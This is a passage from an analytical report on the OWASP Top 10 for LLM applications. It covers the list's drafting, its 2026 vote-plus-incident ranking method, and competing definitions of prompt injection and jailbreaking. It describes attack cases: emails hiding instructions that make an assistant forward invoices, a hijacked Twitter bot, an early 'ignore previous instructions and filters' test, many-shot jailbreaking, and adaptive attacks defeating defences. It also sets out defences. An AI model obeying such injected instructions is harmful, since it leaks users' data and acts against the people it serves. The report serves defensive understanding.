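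Two of the issues exposed a fault in how the document was produced. On 3 January 2024 a user called talesh, evidently Talesh Seeparsan, who was in charge of translation, reported differences between the PDF and its source files. These were written in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses a few symbols to mark headings and lists. In issue 258 he reported that the PDF of the tenth entry contained a bullet point missing from the Markdown. In issue 259 he reported that the two versions of the third entry numbered the prevention advice differently.

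Even small differences like these matter, because a list is only an agreed text if everyone has the same one. A translator who worked from the Markdown would leave out a point that readers of the English PDF had, and two developers who discussed "the fourth measure" could mean different things. Probably somebody laid out the PDF separately and made changes there, or nobody copied later changes from the source into the layout. Expert review and voting do not catch these errors, because they arise after the experts have finished. Translators are more likely to catch them, since they compare versions line by line.

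Both issues were still open more than four months later. In June the volunteers discussed how to handle several PDF versions, including by using templates, and in August they returned to the idea of generating PDFs automatically. Automatic generation would address the cause, because a PDF built directly from the source cannot contain a bullet that the source lacks.

### Why security writers seldom cut

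The requests for additions fit what researchers have found among professional writers. For *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?* (2023), Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who write security advice between September 2021 and March 2022. Twelve were freelancers, six worked for universities and three for companies. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 themes and found a common process of four steps: gathering information, drafting with colleagues, review by senior staff and publication. The process starts again when the advice needs updating.

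The 21 advice writers tried to cover as much as possible. Twenty drew on outside sources, often ISO standards or NIST publications, so a source that covers too much can lead them to do the same. Sixteen updated their advice when a new threat or incident became prominent. Few could say what they deliberately left out, and only four mentioned removing or demoting advice about obsolete technology. One university employee said that somebody ought to go through the old pages, but "that's an area that we're not really that good at".

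Neil and colleagues had wondered whether lawyers were responsible for the breadth of the advice, since a company might list every conceivable precaution to limit its liability. A third of the authors said their legal department took part, another third said it did so occasionally, and the rest said it did not or were unsure. The researchers concluded that legal review could not explain the breadth. A simpler explanation is that adding a warning seems harmless to the writer, while removing one could be embarrassing if the attack then happens.

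The interviewees wrote for employees, students and customers with ordinary knowledge of security. OWASP's volunteers write mainly for developers and security experts, and no senior manager signs off their text. More than half of the interviewees were freelancers, and all of them described their own work, which people do not always do accurately. So the study cannot prove that volunteer groups have the same habits. Still, the pressure to add content does not seem to depend much on the audience, and the tracker shows the same pressure among experts writing for developers.

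OWASP already does part of what the researchers recommend. The researchers advise authors to review everything they have published on a regular schedule, without waiting for an incident. In the April vote, volunteers reconsidered every existing entry, whether or not anything had happened to prompt it. In 2023, Wilson expected updates every six to twelve months, but they have been less frequent. The second edition came out fifteen months after the first, and the third came out in 2026, almost two years after the second.

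### Whether a limit of ten helps

The other safeguard is the number in the title, which limits how many entries the list can hold. The November newsletter described the principle as "a top list, not an everything list". Neil and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts named a total of 118 different security measures as belonging to the "Top 5". Each expert may have had a short list in mind, but nobody made them agree on one. OWASP's limit applies to the group's finished document, so each new entry has to replace an old one or be combined with it. Without the limit, the volunteers could have accepted most of the 34 candidates and avoided much of the arguing.

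However, the limit restricts only the number of headings, not how much goes under each. Volunteers can keep a topic by merging it into a broader entry, then continue adding examples and mitigations through the tracker. Wilson thought overlap between entries was acceptable in a document meant to make people think. This flexibility helps the writers agree, but ten entries may cover far more than ten risks.

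The project can also cover topics outside the list in separate documents. In November 2024, OWASP promoted four companion documents alongside the new list: a guide to deepfakes, a guide to security products, advice on setting up a "center of excellence" for AI security, and a draft on red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The deepfake guide is the clearest case of a topic that had no place in the list and got its own document, though it came out in September 2024, before the final ballot, and so was not a response to the result. Agents also rose in the first vote of 2024, and OWASP later gave them a separate Top 10. According to the vendor guide Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP advises people to read both lists, which total twenty entries, because many real incidents fall on the boundary between them.

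Some companion documents serve a separate need. A chief information security officer who wants to set up a team needs different guidance from a programmer, and a red-teaming guide would never have fitted into a single entry. But the project also wanted its list to be a "one-stop-shop", as Sankar put it in the May newsletter from OWASP (2024), and to suit people with too much to read and a low attention span. Those aims conflict, and the project has used companion documents to pursue both. The limit works well for someone who reads only the list, but it has done little to reduce how much the project publishes. By September 2026, OWASP was announcing the new edition together with a control standard for agents and more guidance on security products.

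There is some evidence that removing entries has become harder, even within the list of ten. The 2025 edition replaced some of the 2023 entries, including insecure plugin design. The 2026 edition changed the order and some of the names but kept all ten topics from 2025. The volunteers may simply have chosen well, but the way they organise the work may also have contributed. OWASP now has a Slack channel named after each of the ten 2025 entries. People who join a channel have good reason to improve its entry and little reason to propose removing it, while somebody with a new risk has no channel to start from.

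### Drafting with machines

Wilson's use of ChatGPT to draft the list in 2023 did little harm because so many people then rewrote it. The volunteers could begin by disagreeing with a draft, which is often easier than starting from a blank page. ChatGPT's suggestions leaned towards problems familiar from web security, and the volunteers knew enough to replace many of them. If he had published the draft unchanged, readers would have had a plausible list with too little coverage of plugins, supply chains and excessive agency.

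Summaries get less scrutiny than entries. The October 2024 newsletter included Wilson's comparison of the old and new lists, which Sankar joked was so insightful that "it has to be generated by AI". Wilson described a "2024 list" as though its contents were settled, although the newsletter was asking people to vote on them. The comparison also presented backdoor attacks as a key new entry and insecure plugin design as a new emphasis, but neither had its own entry in the published edition. Sankar recommended reading these highlights first, then the candidates, and then voting, but some voters probably read only the highlights.

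The Cloud Security Alliance has taken machine assistance further by publishing some research notes with a statement that AI helped to produce them and that they have had no official review. These notes skip the volunteer working groups that, according to its *CSA Research*, normally write its research, so they can come out while an attack is still news. But nobody besides a note's authors has had to agree with it, and readers can't easily tell from fluent text which claims a person has checked.

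The statement on the notes is honest and useful as long as it stays with the text. Someone who copies a definition or recommendation into a company policy will probably credit the Cloud Security Alliance but leave out the statement, so readers of the policy can't tell that the passage did not go through a working group.

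## How risks are ranked by votes and incident data

Volunteers ranked the 2023 and 2025 editions of the LLM list by judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, OWASP combined their vote with a count of recorded incidents, weighting the vote at three quarters and the incidents at one quarter. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time OWASP had "enough data for it to really weigh into the decision making".

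All the figures on the new method come from OWASP, in its report and in interviews with its leaders. Journalists and security companies have repeated and interpreted these figures but have not counted the incidents themselves.

### From 7,714 records to a ranking

OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a risk category. ReversingLabs reports that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to classify. The other 1,075, about 14%, were not counted.

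Those 1,075 records could change the order if some risks are more common among them than others. Companies sometimes describe an attack vaguely so that nobody copies it, which makes the record hard to classify. In the very unlikely case that all 1,075 concerned a single risk, that risk would make up about a seventh of the whole collection, but even a milder imbalance could move an entry in the ranking.

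The word "incident" also covers two kinds of record here. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products, which researchers may have found before any attacker did, while harm databases list events that harmed someone. A chatbot giving a customer false information about a refund belongs in a harm database and would rarely appear in a vulnerability database. The ranking by incidents therefore depends partly on how many records came from each kind of database, which OWASP's announcement does not give. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on the new edition, mentions only the vulnerability databases.

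Neither the announcement nor the coverage gives an error rate for the classifiers. Usually, two people check a classifier by independently labeling a random sample of records and comparing their labels with the classifier's. Each category has to be checked separately, because a classifier that is right 90% of the time overall could still miss half of the records about a rare risk. The true count for that risk could then be twice the reported one.

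There is just as little information about the vote. OWASP's announcement doesn't give the number of voters, a breakdown by occupation or the voting scale. If the project again asked people to choose ten entries, as in 2024, an entry's score may be the share of voters who chose it. That score would show how many people think a risk belongs on the list, but not how serious they think it is. On a scale from one to ten, by contrast, a small group of very worried voters could raise an entry's rank.

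Cyber Security News names Wilson and Rock Lambros as the leads for this edition. OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* identifies Lambros as director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, a security vendor. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the leads' explanation of the split, which was that the list is a consensus product and "one noisy year of data does not get to ..." of practitioners. They considered a one-quarter weight for incident data enough to move an entry where votes and incidents differed widely, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

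### The ranks in 2025 and 2026

Eight of the ten entries changed places:

| Entry in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply chain risks | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
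| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth in Invicti's summary, although Invicti calls excessive agency the biggest climb on the list. Help Net Security says unbounded consumption rose because voters had become more worried about running out of money and computing capacity. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", because an agent may reason at length, call outside services and retry steps that fail. The bill can therefore become very large even if nobody is attacking.

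Excessive agency rose because it ranked high in both the vote and the incident count. Jeremy London of Keeper Security pointed out that most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions were normal. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency should rank so high. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency could leave an organisation less secure. He is objecting to the usual remedy more than to the rank, because an agent may need broad permissions to do its job and still cause a lot of damage with them.

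Commentators disagree about where the vote and the incident data matched best. Michael Bargury of Zenity said in OWASP's announcement that they matched best on excessive agency. Citadelo reports that OWASP had the most confidence in sensitive information disclosure, the only entry near the top where the vote and the data fully matched. Invicti makes both claims in the same post. Comparing the scores behind the ranks would settle the disagreement.

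Scores would also help explain why improper output handling fell five places. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that "everything above it got more urgent" and that output handling had not become safe. He may be right, but the ranks alone can't confirm it, because an entry can fall either when other entries' scores rise or when its own drops.

The 2025 and 2026 editions are also hard to compare because the 2025 ranks came from a vote alone. An entry could move in 2026 because people changed their minds, because OWASP added incident data or because the volunteers widened the entry's scope. Misinformation rose two places from its 2025 rank, but the incident data may not be the cause. Measuring the data's effect would require comparing the final 2026 order with the order from the 2026 vote alone.

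In August 2026, readers could easily find an outdated ranking. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese IT site, reports that on 5 August the project's main page for the Top 10 still showed the 2025 order and called it the latest, although the 2026 edition was already available on another page of the project's site. The main page had not changed when he checked again a week later.

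### What a weight of one quarter does

A weighted average is the simplest way to combine a vote with incident data. Let V be a risk's score in the vote and D its score in the incident data, both between 0 and 1, and let w be the weight of the data. The combined score is

S = (1 − w)V + wD

In this invented example, voters worry a great deal about risk A, which has few recorded incidents (V = 0.95, D = 0.10). Risk B worries them less but has many incidents (V = 0.60, D = 0.90). Risk C scores fairly high on both (V = 0.70, D = 0.70). OWASP gives incident data a weight of 0.25, so A scores 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.74. The table shows the results at other weights.

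| Weight of the data (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | A, C, B |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | A, C, B |
| 0.30 | 0.695 | 0.69 | 0.70 | C, A, B |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | B, C, A |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.70 | B, C, A |

A ranks first at a weight of 0.25, but C overtakes it just above 0.29. B passes A at about 0.30 and C at one third. The order therefore reverses completely between weights of 0.25 and 0.35, with the same votes and incidents. Few people could explain why 0.25 is right and 0.35 is wrong. OWASP's real scores may be much less sensitive to the weight than these, and the project could show this by publishing the ranking at several weights.

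The incident data can also have more influence than its weight suggests. In the example, the vote scores range from 0.60 to 0.95, a spread of 0.35, while the incident scores have a spread of 0.80. After weighting, the vote can separate two risks by at most 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.26, and the data by at most 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.20. The data therefore accounts for over two fifths of the maximum combined difference, despite having a quarter of the weight. If voters give most risks similar scores, the data can decide the order even with a small weight.

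Judging by the published results, OWASP probably averaged scores rather than ranks, unless somebody adjusted the order afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. It came first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would average 2 if it came second on both measures, as the reports of full agreement suggest, and would have taken first place instead of prompt injection.

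When scores are used, prompt injection can stay first only if it won the vote by a wide margin. With the maximum vote score of 1 and a data score close to 0, its combined score would be about 0.75. Another risk with a data score of 0.9 would then rank below it only if its vote score was under 0.70.

If at least ten categories had more incidents than prompt injection, at least one of them must be missing from the published list, which has only nine other entries. OWASP's announcement does not name this category, though it would be useful to know which risk the voters kept out despite a substantial record of incidents.

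### The two large disagreements

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but outside the top ten in the incident data. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect": teams work so hard to stop these attacks that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On misinformation, the leads say that voters underestimate how often a false answer now causes a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of a programming assistant that reports a nonexistent critical vulnerability, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. If the assistant could also change production systems, it might do far more damage.

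OWASP explains both mismatches between the votes and the incident data in ways that raise concern. It treats the incident data as too low for prompt injection but broadly right for misinformation, which it thinks voters underrated. The opposite interpretation also fits the numbers. Voters may overrate prompt injection because it is famous, and public databases may contain too much misinformation because anybody can notice a wrong answer and complain about it. Choosing between these interpretations requires evidence from outside the two rankings.

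The rankings may also differ because votes and incident data measure different things. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused harm. A security engineer may know that false answers are common and still not consider them a security problem. Incident counts also leave out severity unless someone adds it. Three wasted hours and a stolen customer database each count as one incident, so a voter could reasonably rank a rare but disastrous attack above a common nuisance.

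### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

The defense effect is a sensible idea because good defenses reduce the number of recorded incidents. Suppose attackers try prompt injection 10,000 times in a year against well-defended products and succeed 1% of the time, while 500 unchecked false answers cause damage. A complete record would contain 100 injections and 500 false answers. Without the defenses there would be far more successful injections, so the low count would be a poor reason to cut spending on defense.

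But other causes could produce the same 100 records. Perhaps attackers succeeded 1,000 times and victims reported one case in ten. Perhaps all 1,000 cases reached the databases, but the classifiers filed 900 of them under another risk. Or perhaps attackers made only a few hundred attempts, because the technique is less useful to them than security specialists think.

Underreporting is very likely. In the email assistant example, the customer may never learn that the assistant forwarded ten invoices to a stranger. Even if the company finds out, it can change its own servers without reporting the incident to a public database. By contrast, the customer sees a false answer directly. Underreporting could therefore explain much of both disagreements, the low count for prompt injection and the high count for misinformation. The defense effect can also explain much of both if we assume that few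 teams defend against misinformation.

The rules for classifying incidents could matter just as much. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that sorts the ten risks by their part in an attack. Prompt injection, supply chain risks and poisoning are entry points. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and poor output handling make an attack worse. Sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation are the final damage.

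The theft of the invoices involved all three stages. A stranger's instruction got in through an email, the assistant had permission to send mail, and confidential data left the company. If each record gets only one label, a classifier has to choose between prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure. Reports usually give the most detail about the damage, because the victim can see it, while how the attacker got in may remain unknown. A single-label rule would therefore tend to undercount prompt injection. The count also depends on how broadly the term is defined.

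The known results are consistent with this explanation. Disclosure and misinformation, which count as final damage, ranked high by incidents, while prompt injection, a way in, ranked low. The incident ranks of supply chain risks and poisoning, the other two ways in, would make a better test. If they were also low, the labelling rule would be a likely cause, because it affects all three. If they were high, the explanation would have to be specific to prompt injection. OWASP could also give each record every label that applies and count again, which would take little work now that it has the classifiers.

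The remaining possibility is that experts overrate the risk of prompt injection. They have good technical reasons for concern, since an LLM can't reliably separate instructions from data. Every LLM product shares this weakness, but criminals may not exploit it often, perhaps because stealing a password is easier. Vendors and researchers also demonstrate prompt injection constantly, which keeps it in voters' minds whether or not attacks are common.

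Two of Wilson's own remarks to ReversingLabs cast doubt on the simplest version of the defense effect. He said that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful attacks should become more common rather than disappear from the record. He also said that the risks were purely theoretical when the project made its first list. Few companies had defenses against prompt injection in 2023, so defenses are unlikely to explain the lack of incidents then. Still, far fewer companies had LLM applications at the time, and most of those could do little harm.

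The idea is more plausible if limited permissions count as a defence. An attacker may fool the assistant easily but achieve nothing because the assistant cannot send mail. Nobody would report such an attack, and there would be no harm to record. This version fits the leads' main advice to assume that the model will be fooled and make sure that "nothing important breaks". However, it doesn't fully explain the missing records in vulnerability databases, because a researcher can report that a product is open to prompt injection even if no attacker has exploited it.

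Invicti's summary, that low counts "mean the defenses are working", can't be tested, because any count would fit it. A high count would show that prompt injection is dangerous, and a low one would show that teams are defending against it successfully.

If defences are keeping the number of successful injections down, weakly defended products should have more of them than strongly defended ones. A test could compare two groups of email assistants that read strangers' mail and have similar permissions, counting every successful injection over the same months, including those that never become public. If the weakly defended group has clearly more successes per thousand messages from strangers, the defences are making a difference. If both groups have the same low rate, the explanation is wrong for this kind of product, and something else is keeping the number down. The groups would need similar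 customers, since attackers may prefer large companies, which also tend to have better defences.

Logs of blocked attacks would also help. A company that sells filters can count the real attempts they stop, excluding its own tests and customers' experiments. If there are very few, the defences have little to block, and the experts have probably overrated the risk. A large number would support OWASP's explanation, but filters may also flag harmless messages, so someone independent should check a sample.

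Until someone collects such evidence, prompt injection's first place rests on expert judgement and the technical argument about how LLMs process text. Those are respectable grounds, but the incident data doesn't strengthen them. The defense effect is probably part of the explanation, though underreporting and labelling seem at least as likely to matter. Excessive agency provides better support for the leads' advice to limit what a manipulated model can do, because the incident data and the vote agree on that risk.

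How much weight the incident data should get also depends on why the count for prompt injection is low. The leads kept the weight low because chance events can move one year's counts up or down. More years of data would reduce that problem and justify a larger weight. But if defences, underreporting or labelling keep the count too low every year, more data of the same kind will only repeat the error, and a larger weight would make the ranking worse.

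### How the web list uses tests and a survey

OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, by contrast, starts with data from security tests and uses a survey of practitioners to add what the tests miss. For the 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from test data and two from the survey. It kept the survey because test data describes the past. Researchers need time to understand a new kind of flaw, and companies then need time to build tests for it into their tools.

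The test data has an advantage over a collection of incidents because OWASP knows how many applications the testers examined. For the 2021 edition, it measured the share of tested applications that had a given flaw at least once. If testers find a flaw in 40 of 1,000 applications, the rate is 4%. The LLM project has 6,639 classified incidents but doesn't know how many applications ran without trouble, so it can't tell a rare problem in a widely used kind of product from a common problem in a rarely used one.

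Tests also avoid part of the problem with the defense effect, because testers look for flaws whether or not criminals have exploited them or victims would have reported them. But tests find only what the tester knows how to look for, and they show that an attack is possible, not how often anyone attempts it or how much damage it does.

The two lists also use expert opinion differently. The web list's survey can add a category that the data would have left out, while the data selects the rest. In the LLM list, the vote has three quarters of the weight for every entry. Prompt injection won that vote, so under the 2021 web rule it could have taken one of the two survey places and would still have made the 2026 LLM list. OWASP would not have needed the defense effect to justify including it, though the rule alone would not have put it first.

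The LLM project probably could not have adopted the web method in 2026. A tester can often check a web form for SQL injection with a standard set of inputs and get a clear result. With an LLM, a malicious instruction may fail nine times and work the tenth, so the tester has to decide how many attempts to make. Excessive agency is even harder to test for, because the tester must know what the application is for. For example, an assistant that cleans up an inbox needs permission to delete mail, but one that only drafts replies does not.

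Testing companies could start with prompt injection. They could agree to use the same set of attacks and number of attempts, then report how many applications they tested and how many were successfully attacked, with the defences on and, where the customer allows it, off. The difference between the two rates would show how much the defences reduce successful attacks, which counts of public incidents cannot show.

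## Why experts disagree about the meaning of prompt injection

Experts have disagreed for years about what counts as a prompt injection, so the number in OWASP's incident data depends on the definition used to classify them. Some experts include every attempt to get a model to break its rules. Others include only instructions that reach the model inside a document someone else wrote, such as an email from a stranger.

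### How the term got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction, which GPT-3 followed instead of translating. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for this problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He chose the name because developers were building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever the user typed, the same mistake that had led to SQL injection.

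Before Willison named the problem, the security company Preamble had found it and called it "command injection", according to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) by Jeremy McHugh, who works at Preamble. In one early test, Preamble told the model to ignore both its previous instructions and its content filters. In a finished product, the instructions usually come from the application developer, and much of the filtering comes from the company that trained the model. The test therefore combined overriding instructions with bypassing content filters, which experts would later try to separate.

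The name itself caused some of the confusion. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, says that people who hear a new term don't look up the definition but take a guess. He had expected the echo of SQL injection to make his meaning obvious. But many people had never heard of SQL injection, and they assumed that prompt injection meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. He calls that jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. For his next term he chose "lethal trifecta", hoping that nobody could guess what the three things were. (They are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.)

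### What each group means by it

Willison (2024) tried to correct the usage in a March post called "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, differ in the target of the attack. Prompt injection is a class of attacks on applications that work by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and he says an attack that doesn't involve this joining isn't prompt injection. Jailbreaking is a class of attacks on the safety filters inside the model.

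This separates most cases, but not all. Everything the email assistant's customer types is joined to the developer's standing instructions, so a customer who tries to get forbidden content out of the assistant meets the joining condition and also attacks the model's safety filters. Willison would presumably call this jailbreaking because of the target, but his definitions don't settle which term to use when both apply.

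OWASP uses the term much more broadly. In the first edition, OWASP (2023) distinguished direct injections, which overwrite the system prompt, from indirect ones, which come from external sources. McHugh notes that the 2025 edition described jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection that aims to make the model disregard its safety protocols. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition's definition covers input from either a legitimate user or an attacker, as long as it changes the model's behaviour in a way the application developer did not intend. A customer could therefore cause a prompt injection by accident, for example if she pastes in a job advertisement that tells applicants to send a CV and the assistant sends hers. Willison's definition would exclude this case because it involves no attack.

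OWASP's volunteers discussed the two terms before the 2025 edition. Issue 281 on OWASP's tracker, the request to mention many-shot jailbreaking, dates from April 2024, about four weeks after Willison's post. The issue's title also includes "references of prompt injection -> jailbreaking". The arrow probably means that "jailbreaking" should replace "prompt injection" in some places, though it could also mean that the text should link the two terms.

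Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) presents a technique for overriding a model's safety training. The technique doesn't need an application or a developer's instructions. An online index of LLM security publications still files the report under OWASP's prompt injection entry, which is correct under OWASP's broad definition but not under Willison's.

MITRE ATLAS also treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the vendor Pillar Security. ATLAS gives jailbreaking its own technique number, AML.T0054, so an analyst can still count it separately. NIST's position is less clear. Willison complained in January 2024 that NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning wrongly made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, but he was writing about an earlier edition than the current one, NIST AI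 100-2e2025. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that NIST, ATLAS and OWASP share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

Some researchers use "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive in outside data. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 932 papers, uses the term this way. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies only indirect prompt injection and leaves out whatever the user types directly. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, also described this narrow sense in October 2025, when he wrote of attackers who hide malicious instructions "in websites, emails, or other sources". Willison quotes this as a good one-sentence explanation in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts, although his own definition also covers the user's input.

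Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection by how it works and jailbreaking by its purpose, so one attack can be both. An attack is an injection if the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor, for example, is an injection but not a jailbreak. An attack is a jailbreak if it defeats the model's safety training to get content that the model should refuse. If the model has no system prompt, such an attack is only a jailbreak.

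### Three inputs under seven definitions

The email assistant might receive three inputs. In the first, the customer tells it to disregard the developer's rule about polite replies. In the second, the customer coaxes it into explaining something dangerous that its safety training should make it refuse. The third is the stranger's email with the hidden instruction.

| Source of the definition | Customer overrides the application's instructions | Customer coaxes out forbidden content | Email carries hidden instructions |
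|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection |
| OWASP | Direct prompt injection | Jailbreaking, as a form of prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| NIST | Direct prompt injection | Prompt injection in an earlier edition, according to Willison | Indirect prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Direct prompt injection | Jailbreaking, as a form of prompt injection according to Pillar Security | Indirect prompt injection |
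| Iyer and colleagues | Not prompt injection | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection |
| Chang and colleagues | Outside their scope | Outside their scope | Indirect prompt injection |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking, and also prompt injection if it overrides the application's instructions | Prompt injection |

Everyone agrees about the email. The disagreement is about what the customer types, and it matters because the three inputs call for different defences.

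When a customer overrides the application's instructions, the company selling the assistant has to deal with it, because that company wrote the instructions. In September 2022, for example, users got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to post a threat against the president, even though its prompt told it to be positive about remote work. A developer can protect against this by enforcing important rules in ordinary code and keeping secrets out of the prompt. The damage is often limited to embarrassment, since a customer who takes over an assistant for her own mailbox gains access only to her own mail.

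Preventing forbidden content is mainly the model developer's job. The developer can train the model to refuse more reliably, or add classifiers that check requests and answers. The company selling the email assistant can filter the output or switch to another model, but it can't retrain the developer's model. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail doesn't help, because the harm is in the answer itself.

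The application developer is again responsible for dealing with the email, and permissions matter most here. Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, is one version of the advice to limit them. Without supervision, an agent may have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate with the outside. An email assistant that reads strangers' mail and sends replies has all three, so it needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

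Willison likes the rule but has long doubted that user approval works, because users learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. In 2023 he suggested using two models, one that can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and another that processes the untrusted text but has no tools. The first model can refer to the second's summaries by label but has no access to their contents. He called this "a terrible solution" but thought it might be the best available.

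A broad definition puts all three problems in one entry. Its readers are mostly application developers, who may spend time on jailbreaks they can do little about or buy the wrong product. Pillar Security complains that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks they mean. But a narrow definition can also mislead developers. A developer who thinks prompt injection only comes from outside documents may leave a password in the system prompt, where a customer can extract it with a cleverly worded request.

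There is also a technical argument for grouping jailbreaking and prompt injection: attackers use many of the same tricks for both, so the same filters tend to fail. Willison describes a 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who tested 12 published defences against one or the other. They let the attacker keep adjusting the attack and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. One category may be enough for someone comparing filters, but someone deciding what the assistant is allowed to do needs at least two.

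Sander Schulhoff, one of those 14 researchers, changed his definition of prompt injection after a public exchange on X. It began when Goodside presented an attack using invisible text and another user questioned whether it qualified as prompt injection. Willison then explained his distinction, according to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*.

### The comparison with SQL injection

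Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection helped developers see that mixing trusted commands with untrusted text is dangerous, which most programmers had already learned from databases. The comparison also suggested a solution. In his first post, Willison hoped that OpenAI would let developers send instructions and data separately, as programmers do with parameterised queries.

Somebody soon pointed out to Willison that one version of GPT-3 already accepted instructions and input separately, and that attacks still worked through the input. Four days after naming the problem, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from input was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how LLMs worked at the time.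 He had doubted the most useful part of his comparison with SQL injection almost immediately, but the name had already spread.

OWASP's Steve Wilson took longer to change his mind. He told ReversingLabs that when the list first came out, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid. He now says this was wrong and calls prompt injection as unavoidable as death and taxes. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the software company FusionAuth, sees the same change in the list. He says readers of the 2025 edition could still have some hope of a model that would resist being fooled, while the 2026 edition is based on the assumption that every model will be fooled.

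The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also changed its position. In 2023 it suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025, the NCSC's David C was calling the comparison dangerous. A developer who accepts the comparison will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection, and may think the problem is solved after installing a product sold as one.

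David C prefers to describe an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can normally fix this, but an LLM remains confusable, so he offers advice on reducing the risk:

- Developers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limit the tools accordingly.
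- They should be wary of filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack.
- They should log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts and the early ones may give them away.
- If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may be a poor use for an LLM.

The confused deputy describes the stranger's email very well, because the assistant has the right to send mail from the customer's account and the stranger doesn't. But it doesn't describe requests for forbidden content, because a customer who persuades the model to give a dangerous answer isn't using the assistant's access to anything. Anyone who adopts David C's description therefore has a reason to treat jailbreaking separately, even if they don't accept Willison's definitions. In 2023, Willison himself called confused deputy attacks the most dangerous form of prompt injection.

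David C still accepts the historical part of the comparison. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but before most of those websites had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. He worries that companies are now adding LLMs to everything before protecting them, too. This use of the comparison seems fair, because the two problems can have similar histories even if they need different solutions. McHugh finds the comparison useful for describing the parts of an attack but a poor guide to defence.

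Teachers may take longer to change how they explain the term. Course notes from LMU, a university in Los Angeles, call prompt injection "similar to SQL injection" and list jailbreaking as a third type, alongside direct and indirect injection. Students who later build LLM applications could start with this broad definition and with the SQL comparison, which the NCSC warns against.

### What a definition does to a count

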